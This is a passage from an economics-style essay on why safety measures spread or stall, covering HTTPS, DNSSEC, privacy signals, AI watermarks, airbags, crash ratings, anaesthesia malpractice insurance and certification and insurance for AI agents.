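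That loss shrinks as more people sign. If Bob would lose d by rejecting unsigned mail when nobody else signs, and d(1 − x) when a share x do, the condition becomes a + bx ≥ c + d(1 − x). The critical mass then rises to (c + d − a)/(b + d), which is 9/16, or about 56 percent, with d = 6 and the other numbers as before.

Ozment and Schechter did not draw the benefit as a straight line. They used a curve on which the first few partners bring most of the value:

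B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1 and M is the largest possible benefit

If the benefit M is 10, the cost is 4 and there is no private gain, a straight line gives a critical mass of 40 percent and the curve gives 0.24 percent. If the same benefit and cost are counted in units five times as large, M is 2, the cost is 0.8, and the curve gives 19 percent. The critical mass shouldn't depend on the unit of money, so the curve is useful only for its general lesson that a small group can get a measure going if its members mainly deal with each other.

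### Four ways to get started

Ozment and Schechter describe several ways to get past the slow start without requiring everyone to adopt, and four of them fit easily into the formula.

| Approach | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bundling | Raises a, by adding something early adopters want | Designers included a security protocol, IPsec, in the new version of the internet's basic protocol |
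| Subsidy | Lowers c | The US Department of Homeland Security paid for free security software |
| Closed groups | Makes x high inside the group | Companies bought fax machines to connect their own offices |
| Coordination | Raises x in one step | A consortium helps the financial services industry coordinate its adoption of new technology |

Secure Shell (SSH), a tool for controlling a distant computer, is their best example of a closed group. Administrators had long worried that intruders would steal passwords sent over older tools. They could switch a whole organisation at once, and because most connections ran between its own machines, the organisation got nearly the full benefit immediately. Switching was also easy because the new command looked and worked like the ones it replaced.

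Adoption within a closed group doesn't always lead to wider use. IPsec, which can encrypt any internet traffic, became common in companies that let staff connect from home, but outsiders had no reason to adopt it because those connections were no use to them.

A fifth approach, the partial mandate, compels only enough adopters to reach critical mass. Visa and Mastercard tried it in the early years of online shopping by making merchants encrypt their websites. The merchants complied, but adoption then stalled. By 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 website certificates, compared with 40 million registered names ending in .com.

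Ozment and Schechter also forecast the adoption of DNSSEC, a set of signatures for the system that turns a name such as example.com into a computer's address. They expected government purchasing rules, subsidised software and bundled features to be enough for widespread adoption, though they were unsure how quickly it would happen. Eleven years later, *An End-to-End View of DNSSEC Ecosystem Management* (2017) reported that only 1 percent of .com, .org and .net domains attempted to deploy it. Misell, Steurer and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* that widespread deployment had "not yet come to fruition".

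DNSSEC protects a visitor only if the domain is signed and the visitor's software checks the signature. The 2017 study found that just 12 percent of the servers that asked for signatures then checked them. Subsidies lowered the cost of both signing and checking, but neither side had a reason to start without the other.

### How the web became encrypted

Adoption of web encryption also stalled, then recovered. When a browser loads a page over HTTP, anyone on the path between the browser and the site can read or alter it. HTTPS encrypts the connection and uses a certificate to prove that the site controls its domain name. Certificate authorities issue the certificates, and browsers keep lists of the authorities they accept.

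*Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues) reports that in 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year to certify one site. Installing a certificate often took an administrator over an hour, and someone had to repeat the work whenever the certificate expired. About a fifth of certificates lapsed before their owners renewed them.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015 with free certificates that software could request, install and renew. The two features depended on each other, because nobody could afford to issue millions of free certificates by hand, and a hosting company could not easily automate certificates for all its customers if it had to pay for each one. Wix, a website builder, used Let's Encrypt to encrypt every customer's site. In 2018 the organisation spent about $3 million and ended the year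 serving 150 million websites, or about two cents per site.

Let's Encrypt also avoided the problem that held back DNSSEC. An established authority, IdenTrust, vouched for its certificates, so nearly every browser accepted them on the first day. A site that installed one protected its visitors immediately, even if no other site had joined. An alternative system called DANE, published in 2012, needed browsers to change first. Browser makers and sites each had no reason to adopt it until the other did. Aas and colleagues found essentially no websites using it in 2019.

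Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, measures how many pages its users load over HTTPS. Let's Encrypt (2016) and Threatpost reported the early figures. Josh Aas, who directs Let's Encrypt, gave later figures in *Looking Forward to 2019* (2018) and, with Sarah Gran, in *Let's Encrypt Has Issued a Billion Certificates* (2020). The two most recent figures come from Tech Newsday's *Let's Encrypt issues three billionth certificate* and ISRG (2025), the organisation that runs Let's Encrypt.

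| Date | Firefox page loads over HTTPS | Around that time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 39.5% | Let's Encrypt opens |
| June 2016 | 45% | |
| January 2017 | 50% | Google's Chrome browser labels unencrypted pages that collect passwords or card numbers "Not secure" |
| June 2017 | 58% | |
| January 2018 | 67% | Label has covered any unencrypted page where users type since October |
| December 2018 | 77% | Label has covered all unencrypted pages since July |
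| February 2020 | 81% | |
| November 2022 | 82% | |
| Late 2025 | About 80% | |

The encrypted share is higher in Chrome. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that it rose from between 30 and 45 percent in 2015, depending on the operating system, to between 95 and 99 percent around 2020, and then flattened. The two browsers have different users, and the share also varies by country. ISRG puts the Firefox figure for the United States close to 95 percent. Much of what remains unencrypted is probably on private networks, such as a company's internal pages or the settings page of a home router. A certificate authority can't certify an address like 192.168.0.1, because millions of separate networks use it.

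It is hard to say how much of the rise each push caused. Google began ranking encrypted sites higher in search results in 2014, but it called the signal "very lightweight" and said that it affected fewer than 1 percent of searches (*HTTPS as a ranking signal*, 2014). Growth was fastest in 2017, after the first browser labels, which fits the idea that warnings worked. But Google had announced its plan to label every unencrypted site well before then, so some sites may have switched early, and the free certificates were spreading at the same time.

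Let's Encrypt accounted for a large share of the websites that adopted encryption but a small share of encrypted visits. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 consistently popular sites and found that the share without encryption fell from 44 percent in September 2015 to 14 percent in January 2019, when about a fifth of the sites used Let's Encrypt. But in September 2019 its certificates secured only 3.7 percent of the new encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's test version, because most of those connections went to large sites that bought certificates elsewhere. Free certificates led small sites to adopt encryption, but large sites could always afford a certificate, so something else must have led them to adopt it.

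Encryption also doesn't protect visitors from dishonest sites, because a certificate proves only that they have reached the named site. By 2019, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used HTTPS by some measures, and critics blamed Let's Encrypt for certifying many of them. Its founders replied that an authority can't see what a site will publish after it gets its certificate.

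### How voluntary is a gatekeeper's condition?

Browser makers are gatekeepers, since a site that displeases them can lose visitors, but they also had to wait for adoption. If a browser had warned people about most of the web in 2015, they would have learned to ignore the warnings or switched browsers. Google (2018) waited to announce that Chrome would label all unencrypted pages "not secure" until 81 of the 100 most visited sites already used HTTPS by default. Emily Schechter, a manager on the Chrome security team, expected that by July "the balance will be tipped enough", according to iTnews' *Chrome will mark all HTTP sites 'not secure' from July*.

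A stronger warning took eight more years. Ozment and Schechter had complained in 2006 that browsers still tried the insecure connection first and left users to notice whether a page was encrypted. Few users did. The "Not secure" label also relied on users noticing it, and it appeared only after the connection, when an attacker might already have acted. In October 2026 Google began showing every Chrome user a warning before the first unencrypted connection to a public site. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that a label was the strongest warning possible while unencrypted traffic was common. Users can still click through, and Chrome won't warn them again about a site they visit regularly.

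The change is bearable because few unencrypted sites are left to warn about. Nearly 95 percent of desktop users see no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1 percent see three or more, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026). The high share of encrypted sites let Google treat a missing certificate as suspicious, a benefit that early adopters could not have had.

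This was more voluntary for website owners than for certificate authorities. The owner of a hobby site could have ignored Chrome's label in 2018 and lost only a few nervous readers. In April 2018, according to EFF, an American digital rights group, Google began requiring certificate authorities to record new certificates in public logs. Chrome had about 59 percent of the browser market, so an authority that refused would have been selling certificates that caused trouble for most web visitors.

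Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* sets the next deadline. On 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that sign with a widely used type of key, as part of a faster move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such an authority will see a full-page warning. For the site's owner, this is much like a legal requirement, except that no legislature voted on it and the owner can't appeal to a court in the ordinary way.

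Google has so far used this power with some care. Its engineers announced the 2026 warning a year ahead, tried it on a small share of users, exempted private addresses and contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic. But Google chose to take these steps, and site owners had no right to them. Google also had an interest in the result. It depends on web advertising, and Aas and colleagues list advertisements inserted by internet providers among the threats that HTTPS blocks. Here Google's interest happened to match the public's. Anyone who hopes that a gatekeeper will spread a safety measure should check whether the two still match once the measure becomes a burden to the gatekeeper.

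### A signal that websites could ignore

Do Not Track was another web measure that relied on a browser setting. From 2011, Firefox users could tick a box that made the browser send every website a signal asking it not to track them across the web. Other browsers added the same setting, which took users almost no effort to turn on.

Almost no websites acted on the Do Not Track signal. When Microsoft switched it on by default in Internet Explorer 10 in 2012, advertising groups objected that a default did not express a user's choice. A 2013 California law required sites to state how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by stating that it did nothing. In January 2019 the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes web standards, closed its Do Not Track working group for lack of adoption. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year, partly because trackers could use the signal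 to help tell one browser from another. Mozilla removed it from Firefox in 2025.

Users sent the signal, but websites bore the cost of honouring it, because they earned less from advertisements if they stopped tracking. A site gained nothing from honouring the signal, and nothing more if other sites honoured it too. With b = 0, (c − a)/b is undefined, so there was no critical mass of sites to reach, however many users ticked the box.

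Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, uses almost the same technical method. A browser or an add-on sends a signal that asks the site not to sell or share the visitor's personal data. The difference is that California law already gave residents the right to refuse such sales, and the state's rules require companies to treat the signal as a valid refusal. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal. Colorado has required companies to honour it since July 2024, and about a dozen states now have similar rules.

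Starting in January 2027, a California law signed in October 2025 will also require browser companies to offer a setting that sends the signal, so users will no longer need to find a special browser or add-on. The protection still depends on where the visitor lives, and a regulator has to catch a site that quietly ignores the signal. But companies now risk a penalty for ignoring it, which they did not with Do Not Track.

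### Marking what AI makes

AI companies face both kinds of problem when they mark the text, images and sound that their systems produce. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself that suitable software can detect. Teachers, newspapers and election officials would like every AI system to add one.

OpenAI built a watermark for ChatGPT's text and did not release it. In August 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the tool had been ready for about a year and could identify ChatGPT's writing 99.9 percent of the time, given enough text. In a 2023 survey commissioned by OpenAI, people around the world supported a detection tool by four to one. But in another survey, nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added a watermark and a rival did not. OpenAI also worried that the tool might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language, and that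 anyone could defeat it by having another model reword the text.

The users in the second survey said they would leave because the survey's condition gave them somewhere else to go. If every popular chatbot marked its text, each company would lose far fewer users. The formula represents this loss as the extra cost d(1 − x), which falls as others adopt. OpenAI's position in 2024 therefore resembled Bob's, since there was a critical mass but no company wanted to be first.

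Google went first, with a watermark called SynthID. A language model chooses each word from a list of likely candidates. SynthID uses a secret key to give each candidate a hidden score, then runs a small tournament among them so that high-scoring words win slightly more often. A detector with the key averages the scores over a passage. Watermarked writing averages higher than ordinary writing, which scores at about the level of chance. Short answers and answers with only one sensible wording are hard to identify.

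Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024, *Nature*) tested whether the watermark made answers worse. Google added it to some of its Gemini chatbot's replies and compared ratings across nearly 20 million responses. The shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed between watermarked and unwatermarked replies by hundredths of a percentage point, and the differences were not statistically significant.

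This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't damage the writing. It doesn't address the worry in OpenAI's survey, because people rating a reply could not see the watermark in it. A student who fears being caught may think an answer excellent and still prefer a chatbot that doesn't watermark its text. Google lowered the cost for other companies by releasing the text watermark as free software in October 2024, which is a subsidy in the sense of the table above. But each company that uses it will have its own secret key, so a teacher would need a way to check for each company's watermark.

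How useful a mark is depends on which question the reader asks. One company's watermark is enough to show that a passage came from that company's system. Showing that a passage did not come from any AI system needs nearly all of them to take part. Suppose half of the essays a teacher receives are AI-written and nobody removes the marks. This is the chance that an unmarked essay is AI-written:

| Share of AI essays that carry a detectable mark | Chance that an unmarked essay is AI-written |
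|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |

The first AI tools to mark their output help little, and most of the benefit comes when nearly all tools do it. People who want to deceive will choose a tool that leaves no mark, which is the weakest-link problem again. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can also switch the marking off.

Content Credentials attach a signed record to a file. The record can show which camera or program made the file and any edits made to it, and a signature that no longer matches reveals tampering. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others formed a coalition in 2021 to write the standard, so that makers of cameras, editing software and image generators could adopt the same one. Honest photographers can use the credentials to prove where a picture came from, a private gain that a watermark on AI text lacks.

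The weakness is in getting the record to viewers. It usually disappears when someone takes a screenshot, and many platforms delete it when they process an upload. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description. The coalition had signed up many of the companies that attach the record, but the record doesn't help viewers who never see it, just as signing a domain doesn't protect anyone if nobody checks the signature.

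Lawmakers have begun to put pressure on both sides. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer generative systems to mark their output, including text, in a form that machines can detect. Companies that refuse can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rule was set to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission then proposed extra time for systems already on the market. The deadlines under discussion for those systems ranged from November 2026 to February 2027, so it is too early to tell how well companies will comply.

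California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and sound but not text. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users, and its amended start date was also 2 August 2026. The companies that provide these generators must embed a hidden mark in the output and give the public a free tool to detect it. From January 2027, large online platforms must show users the origin information in files, and websites that host AI models may not knowingly offer generators that don't embed the mark. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let people embed origin information in what they record.

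The order of these dates makes sense because generators begin adding marks before platforms have to display them, so neither can use the other's absence as an excuse. The law also makes gatekeepers of the websites that host models. But the rules leave a gap for text, where OpenAI was most reluctant. In California a chatbot company can still leave its text unmarked, and in Europe the practical value of the duty will depend on whether marks survive rewording.

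### Spreading standards for safety research

Researchers who want stricter standards for their own field have the same difficulty. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for research on whether AI systems are safe. The principles include publishing failed results, stating what remains uncertain, and having outsiders check the main claims.

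Outside checking is rare at present. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none whose central claim was backed by an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence, but even at the statistical upper limit of 28 percent of papers, outside checking would be uncommon.

If only one laboratory adopted the code, it would have to do the documentation and checking while its rivals used that time to build stronger models. Navaie therefore wants institutions to change what adopters gain, and suggests three ways to do so.

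- Publication venues could refuse major safety claims that lack full materials for replication and a report from an independent team that tried to break the result. Medical journals already use their power over publication to promote standard reporting of clinical trials.
- Funders could set aside 5 to 10 percent of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims, so that no laboratory has to find the money to test its competitors' work.
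- Regulators and standards bodies could write the requirements into existing rules and government purchasing, which would turn compliance into a selling point.

In the formula, a venue's rule raises a, because each author gets published by complying, whatever other authors do. A funder's grants lower c. Neither needs a critical mass of laboratories. But if one conference becomes much stricter than the others, authors may submit their papers elsewhere, so the conferences may have to tighten their rules together.

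A rule of this kind can also produce adoption in name only. Navaie proposes checking randomly chosen papers after acceptance and picking by lottery which major claims must be independently tested. Whether that deters cheating depends on the chance of being caught and the penalty. In an invented example, faking the required materials saves an author three weeks, and being caught sets the author back the equivalent of a year's work. Faking is then no longer worthwhile if the venue checks more than 3 in 52 papers, about 6 percent. The rate would have to be much higher if half the fakes passed the check, or if the only penalty were a correction on a website.

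Venues have less power over the companies whose research matters most. Frontier developers often publish their safety results on their own websites the day they release a model, without needing a conference's approval. Navaie concedes that none of the three routes removes the disadvantage for a laboratory that competes purely on capability. Purchasing rules look more promising for those firms, because government agencies and large companies buy their products, and a firm that wants a contract can't avoid the buyer's rules by publishing elsewhere.

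The code is also untested. Navaie's team scored eight well-known papers against it, and a second person who scored three of them mostly agreed. This shows that people can apply the scoring, but not that papers with high scores are more often right. Navaie proposes a trial in which a venue, funder or laboratory adopts the code for one group of projects and compares them with a similar group under the present rules. One willing funder could run that trial without waiting for others.

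## Make safety visible to buyers and insurers

A government agency that wants to buy only from careful AI companies has to know which ones are careful. The economist George Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show what happens when buyers can't tell. (A lemon is American slang for a bad car.)

In the example, owners know how good their cars are and buyers don't. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from nothing to $20,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should then change hands, because a sale could leave both sides better off. But at a price of $20,000, all the owners want to sell, so the average car on offer is worth only $15,000 to a buyer, and nobody will pay the price. If the price falls to $15,000, the owners of the best cars keep them, and the average car left is worth only $11,250 to a buyer. At any price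 p, the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and 3/2 × p/2 = 3p/4 to a buyer, which is less than p, so nobody buys a car.

Buyers' inability to judge quality can do more damage when the quality is safety, because a company chooses how safe to make its product. Suppose customers would pay $30 a month more for an AI agent that doesn't leak their files, and that preventing leaks costs the vendor $10. If half the vendors are careful and customers can't tell which, they will pay about $15 extra for any agent. A careful vendor keeps $5 of that and a careless one keeps all $15, so each vendor can gain $10 by no longer preventing leaks. As more of them do this, the extra that customers will pay falls to nothing. As Akerlof pointed out, the reward for quality in such a market goes mainly to the whole group of sellers rather than to the one who provided it.

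A test can fix this without being perfect. Suppose careful vendors pass it with probability h and careless ones with probability l, and a pass lets a vendor charge P more. If care costs c, it pays when

(h − l) × P > c

Suppose passing a safety test earns a vendor an extra $30 and taking care costs $10. Vendors then gain from taking care only if the gap between the pass rates of careful and careless vendors is more than a third. If 90 percent of careful vendors and 20 percent of careless ones pass, care earns an extra 0.7 × $30 = $21 on average. If 95 percent and 70 percent pass, care earns only $7.50, and vendors will stop taking it even though the test fails few careful vendors.

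Four remedies give buyers information of this kind. They differ in who pays if the information is wrong.

| Remedy | What the buyer learns | Who loses if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How competing products did on the same tests | The rater, but only its reputation |
| Certificate | That an outside body has passed the product | The certifier, but only its reputation |
| Warranty | That the seller will pay if the product fails | The seller |
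| Insurance | That an insurer will cover the risk, and at what price | The insurer |

### Airbags that few people bought

In 1970 General Motors told the American government that it would fit airbags to all its cars by 1975. Three years later it cut its planned production of airbag cars from a million to 150,000. It built about 10,000, all large models, in the 1974 to 1976 model years, according to *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, a background paper from the early 1980s. Smith (1977), in *Air Bag Update*, counted about 11,000, including a test fleet. The company blamed a lack of demand, though its officials acknowledged they had done too little to promote the airbag. A court had also eased the pressure on the company by overturning the government's proposed airbag rule.

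Buyers had little evidence for judging airbags, because an airbag does nothing its owner can see until a serious crash. Smith thought even 400 million miles of driving were too few for valid conclusions about the benefits, and estimates of effectiveness ranged from 25 to 79 percent. Some people also feared airbags would inflate by accident. Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983), a study for the government based partly on interviews with dealers and consumers, concluded that such fears and doubts let people dismiss the airbag as not worth its price.

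*Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) reports that the three big Detroit companies sold just over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. The main reason for the increase was a 1984 rule that required a growing share of new cars, and all of them by the 1990 model year, to protect occupants automatically. Companies could comply with either airbags or automatic seat belts.

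The rule changed the alternative to an airbag car. In 1974 it was a cheaper ordinary car, but in 1990 it was often a car with an automatic belt, which many drivers hated. Because carmakers now had to spend money on protection, they also had a reason to advertise it, which General Motors had lacked. About a third of buyers in the 1990s called safety the most important feature of a car, up from fewer than a tenth in the 1980s. Abeles and colleagues think that buyers' growing concern for safety and the spread of airbags reinforced each other, but that regulation largely forced carmakers' race to install airbags. Congress made airbags compulsory in a 1991 law.

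Even then, some people would have refused airbags. *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life* (2012) estimated what used-car buyers would pay for airbags, based on the year each model gained them. The estimates are imprecise, but a sizable share of buyers seem to have placed a negative value on airbags, probably because they distrusted them.

### What crash ratings changed

Crash ratings let buyers compare cars without understanding the engineering. The US government started its crash-test programme in the late 1970s, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers set up, began its own tests in 1995. The ratings also needed a legal requirement. According to AAA's *Safety Ratings*, carmakers have had to print the government's stars on the window sticker since 2006, so they can't leave off a bad score.

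*Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013) compares the sales dealers reported in the weeks before and after the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) released results from a new crash test in 2012. Sales of the highly rated Volvo S60 rose by 41 percent and sales of the Subaru Forester by 14 percent, while sales of the Jeep Patriot, which was rated poor, fell by only 2 percent. This suggests that a good rating helps a car more than a bad one hurts it. The evidence is weak, because it covers only one week after the results and IIHS has an interest in showing that its ratings matter.

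Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, use a better method. The institute bases its Top Safety Pick award on eight tests, one of which now covers crash-prevention technology such as automatic braking, and it changes the pass marks every year. One car can therefore have the award while another with the same test results does not. Duong and Scott used these differences, with Texas vehicle registrations from 2014 to 2019, to separate the effect of the award from the effect of the car's quality. They conclude that buyers respond to the award itself.

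The same work shows a limit of ratings, which cover the buyer's own safety but not the safety of others. An extra 1,000 pounds of weight protects the people inside a car but raises the risk of death in the car it hits by as much as 47 percent. Crash ratings leave out weight because a test against a fixed barrier imitates a collision between cars of equal size. Duong and Scott estimate that including weight would make the ratings more accurate but the roads worse, because buyers would choose heavier cars, at an immediate cost to others of up to $215 million in deaths. An AI rating could fail similarly if it measured how well a model protects a business's data but not how readily the model helps someone attack other people.

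### Cheaper insurance for anaesthetists

American anaesthetists adopted new safety measures quickly in the 1980s, and insurers rewarded them. At Harvard's nine teaching hospitals, anaesthetists were 3 percent of the medical faculty but accounted for more than 12 percent of malpractice payouts, according to *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020). In many of the worst cases, the patient stopped getting oxygen, for instance because a breathing tube had gone into the wrong passage, and nobody noticed in time.

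In 1985 a Harvard committee wrote compulsory standards for monitoring patients under anaesthesia. The committee expected resistance but met none, according to *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986). The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar standards in October 1986. These required an anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and use an alarm that sounded if the ventilator became disconnected. They also encouraged the use of two newer devices, the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. The society added continuous oximetry to the standard in 1989.

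In 1987 a state-controlled malpractice insurer in Massachusetts agreed to give discounts to anaesthetists who followed the standards and used both devices where appropriate. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) gives the yearly premiums for those who qualified. The last column subtracts the 20 percent discount for the most commonly compared type of policy, which covers any injury that occurs during the year.

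| From July | Premium | After discount |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement took effect | $24,268 | none |
| 1988 | $20,210 | $16,168 |
| 1989 | $20,088 | $16,070 |
| 1990 | $17,219 | $13,775 |

This is a fall of 43 percent. Eichhorn reports that premiums at Harvard fell by 66 percent between 1986 and 1991. Insurers elsewhere offered similar terms, and a Texas insurer raised its discount from 6 percent to 25 percent within about three years.

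Injuries seem to have fallen too. The Massachusetts insurer received no claims for oxygen deprivation between January 1988 and March 1989, and two in the following eleven months. Turpin puts the earlier rate at six to eight a year. Pierce (1989), in *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining*, counts 27 major claims in the eighteen months before 1987, or 18 a year, so the size of the fall depends on which earlier rate is right.

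The accident record at Harvard is less conclusive than its fame suggests. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a chapter in a review of medical evidence, describes eight preventable accidents among more than a million patients from 1976 to 1988, only one of them after the standards took effect. But the standards were in place for about a quarter of that period. If they had made no difference and patients were spread evenly over the period, there would have been about a 37 percent chance that at most one of the eight accidents fell in that last quarter.

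Eichhorn, who chaired the Harvard committee, finds the premiums more convincing, because insurers have a financial interest in not setting them too low. This is a fair point, but premiums for all doctors were falling in some places, and Pierce noted that better training and better practitioners might explain part of the change.

It is also unclear how much the discounts helped. One Colorado insurer published guidelines without requiring them or offering a discount for following them, and its claims still fell. Many anaesthetists already worked roughly as the standards prescribed, and anyone who injured a patient while ignoring them could expect to lose in court. So insurers probably reinforced a change that the profession and the courts had started. They could do this because they paid for the injuries, could trace most of them to one doctor, and could check whether that doctor had used the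 devices. In Alabama, for example, anaesthetists who wanted the discount had to document that they used the devices.

### When customers pay for an AI model's accidents

Businesses that build products on an AI model may also lose money when it goes wrong. Suppose several travel agencies use the same company's model to answer customers, and it gives one agency's customer bad advice about cancelling a booking. That agency loses the customer or pays a fine. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models whether such losses give the AI company, here called the provider, a reason to make the model safer.

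The model has four steps:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do.
2. Each business bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each business decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The businesses compete for customers.

Each business's cost for every unit it sells is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the number of training examples the provider uses and k the number the business adds. The provider's examples are more general and so less useful to any one business, which is why ρ is less than 1. The letter b is the cost of the accidents that training can prevent, β is how quickly training prevents them, and a is everything else. The business keeps adding examples until one more would cost more than it saves, which happens when its total, k + n^ρ, reaches

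(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of an example and A is how much profit the business loses when its unit cost rises by one.

As an invented example, suppose β = 1, bA = 900 and λ = 1, so each business wants a total of √900 = 30. If the provider's training is worth 10 to it, the business adds 20 and saves the cost of the other 10. The provider can therefore charge more for a safer model, even though accidents cost it nothing directly. Now suppose ten businesses pay a fixed subscription, ρ is ½, the provider's examples cost ¼ each, and bargaining gives the provider half of what the businesses save.

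| Provider's examples | Their cost | Saved by the ten businesses | Provider's half | Provider's net gain | Net gain to everyone in the trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 25 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 400 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The provider stops at 100 examples because that maximizes its own gain, although 400 would be best for it and its customers together. The ten businesses would gain by jointly paying for the other 300, but each bargains alone. The finished products are equally safe in all three rows because every business tops up to 30, so at this scale the provider makes safety cheaper but doesn't increase it. In a market with enough customers, the provider can profit from supplying more safety than any of them would have wanted, and they then add nothing themselves.

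Competition gives the businesses another reason to invest in safety. An agency with fewer costly mistakes can sell more cheaply and take customers from the others. This is a gain for the agency but only a transfer within the trade. With m businesses whose products are interchangeable to a degree γ between 0 and 1, each values a cut in its own costs (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as highly as the whole trade would. For ten businesses and γ = ½, that is four times as highly, and each buys 30 units of safety when 15 would maximize their joint profit.

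That comparison is with what a cartel would choose. Competition also shrinks each business's sales and margins, so there is less to protect. In the same example, each business would buy about 49 units if their products did not compete. Tsoy finds that stronger competition can therefore lower the total, so competition does not always make AI safer.

The model leaves out catastrophic risk, and its main version leaves out harm to consumers. Harm to strangers matters in the same way, because a business responds only to the accidents it pays for. If strangers bore three-quarters of the cost of accidents, b would be a quarter of its full value and each business would buy half as much safety as if it bore the full cost. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful, but in real models it can cause refusals and reduce accuracy.

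The most important assumption here is that the businesses know how much safety training the provider has done when they bargain over the fee, so the model has no lemons problem. A real customer sees a demonstration, some published test scores and perhaps a certificate. If the customer can't tell whether the provider used 400 safety training examples or none, the provider can't charge more for using 400, and this incentive to do the training disappears.

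There seems to be no independent evidence yet of how much business customers will pay for a safer model. Tsoy's paper is theoretical, and most claims that customers will pay for safety come from companies selling it. Researchers could test the claim with Duong and Scott's method by finding a certifier that changes its pass mark, then comparing the sales of vendors that gained or lost certification even though their test results stayed the same.

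### Certificates, warranties and insurance for AI agents

In 2026 companies began selling proof of safety for AI agents. One certificate, AIUC-1, is named after the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance market. To get it, an agent goes through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures modelled on real ones, such as invented answers and hidden instructions, according to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, says it is the first company to get insurance based on the certificate. Its announcement presents the certificate and insurance as reasons for large companies to trust its agents with important work. This is a sales pitch, but it also shows what ElevenLabs thinks buyers want.

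Linking certificates to insurance policies is promising because an insurer loses money if the test passes careless vendors. The insurer could also tell the vendor what to fix. The test's pass rates would be more useful to buyers than the certificate alone because, by the formula above, a certificate that nearly every applicant earns gives them little information. A vendor that retakes the test until it passes may have learned only how to pass it.

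Warranties reduce how much buyers need to trust vendors. Suppose two vendors each promise to pay a customer $1,000 if their agent leaks the customer's file, and the yearly chance of a leak is 1 percent for the careful vendor and 5 percent for the careless one. The promise costs the careful vendor an average of $10 a year and the careless one $50, so the careless vendor can't match it without raising its price or taking more care. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over what its Copilot assistants produced, and to pay any damages, provided they had used the product's built-in filters. This condition protects Microsoft and gives customers a reason to leave the filters on. But a warranty covers only losses the buyer notices and can prove, and only up to what the seller can pay.

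But insurers are adding AI exclusions to general and professional liability policies, and most customers haven't checked, according to Lucas (2026), *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government interventions to build an AI insurance market that would speed up AI adoption. New policies are filling some of the gap. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes one for small and medium-sized firms. It will cover losses when an agent exceeds its authority, exposes data or acts without a required approval, and goes on sale on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

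Insurers also face a lemons problem. Akerlof used the idea to explain why Americans over 65 struggled to buy medical insurance in the 1960s. As the price rose, healthier people dropped out, which left sicker customers and pushed the price up again. Likewise, a firm that knows its AI agents are reckless will be the most eager to insure them. The obvious answer is to test the agents before setting a price. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (2026) reports that insurers often use simulations for this, in effect auditing the technology.

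### Why the worst risks go uninsured

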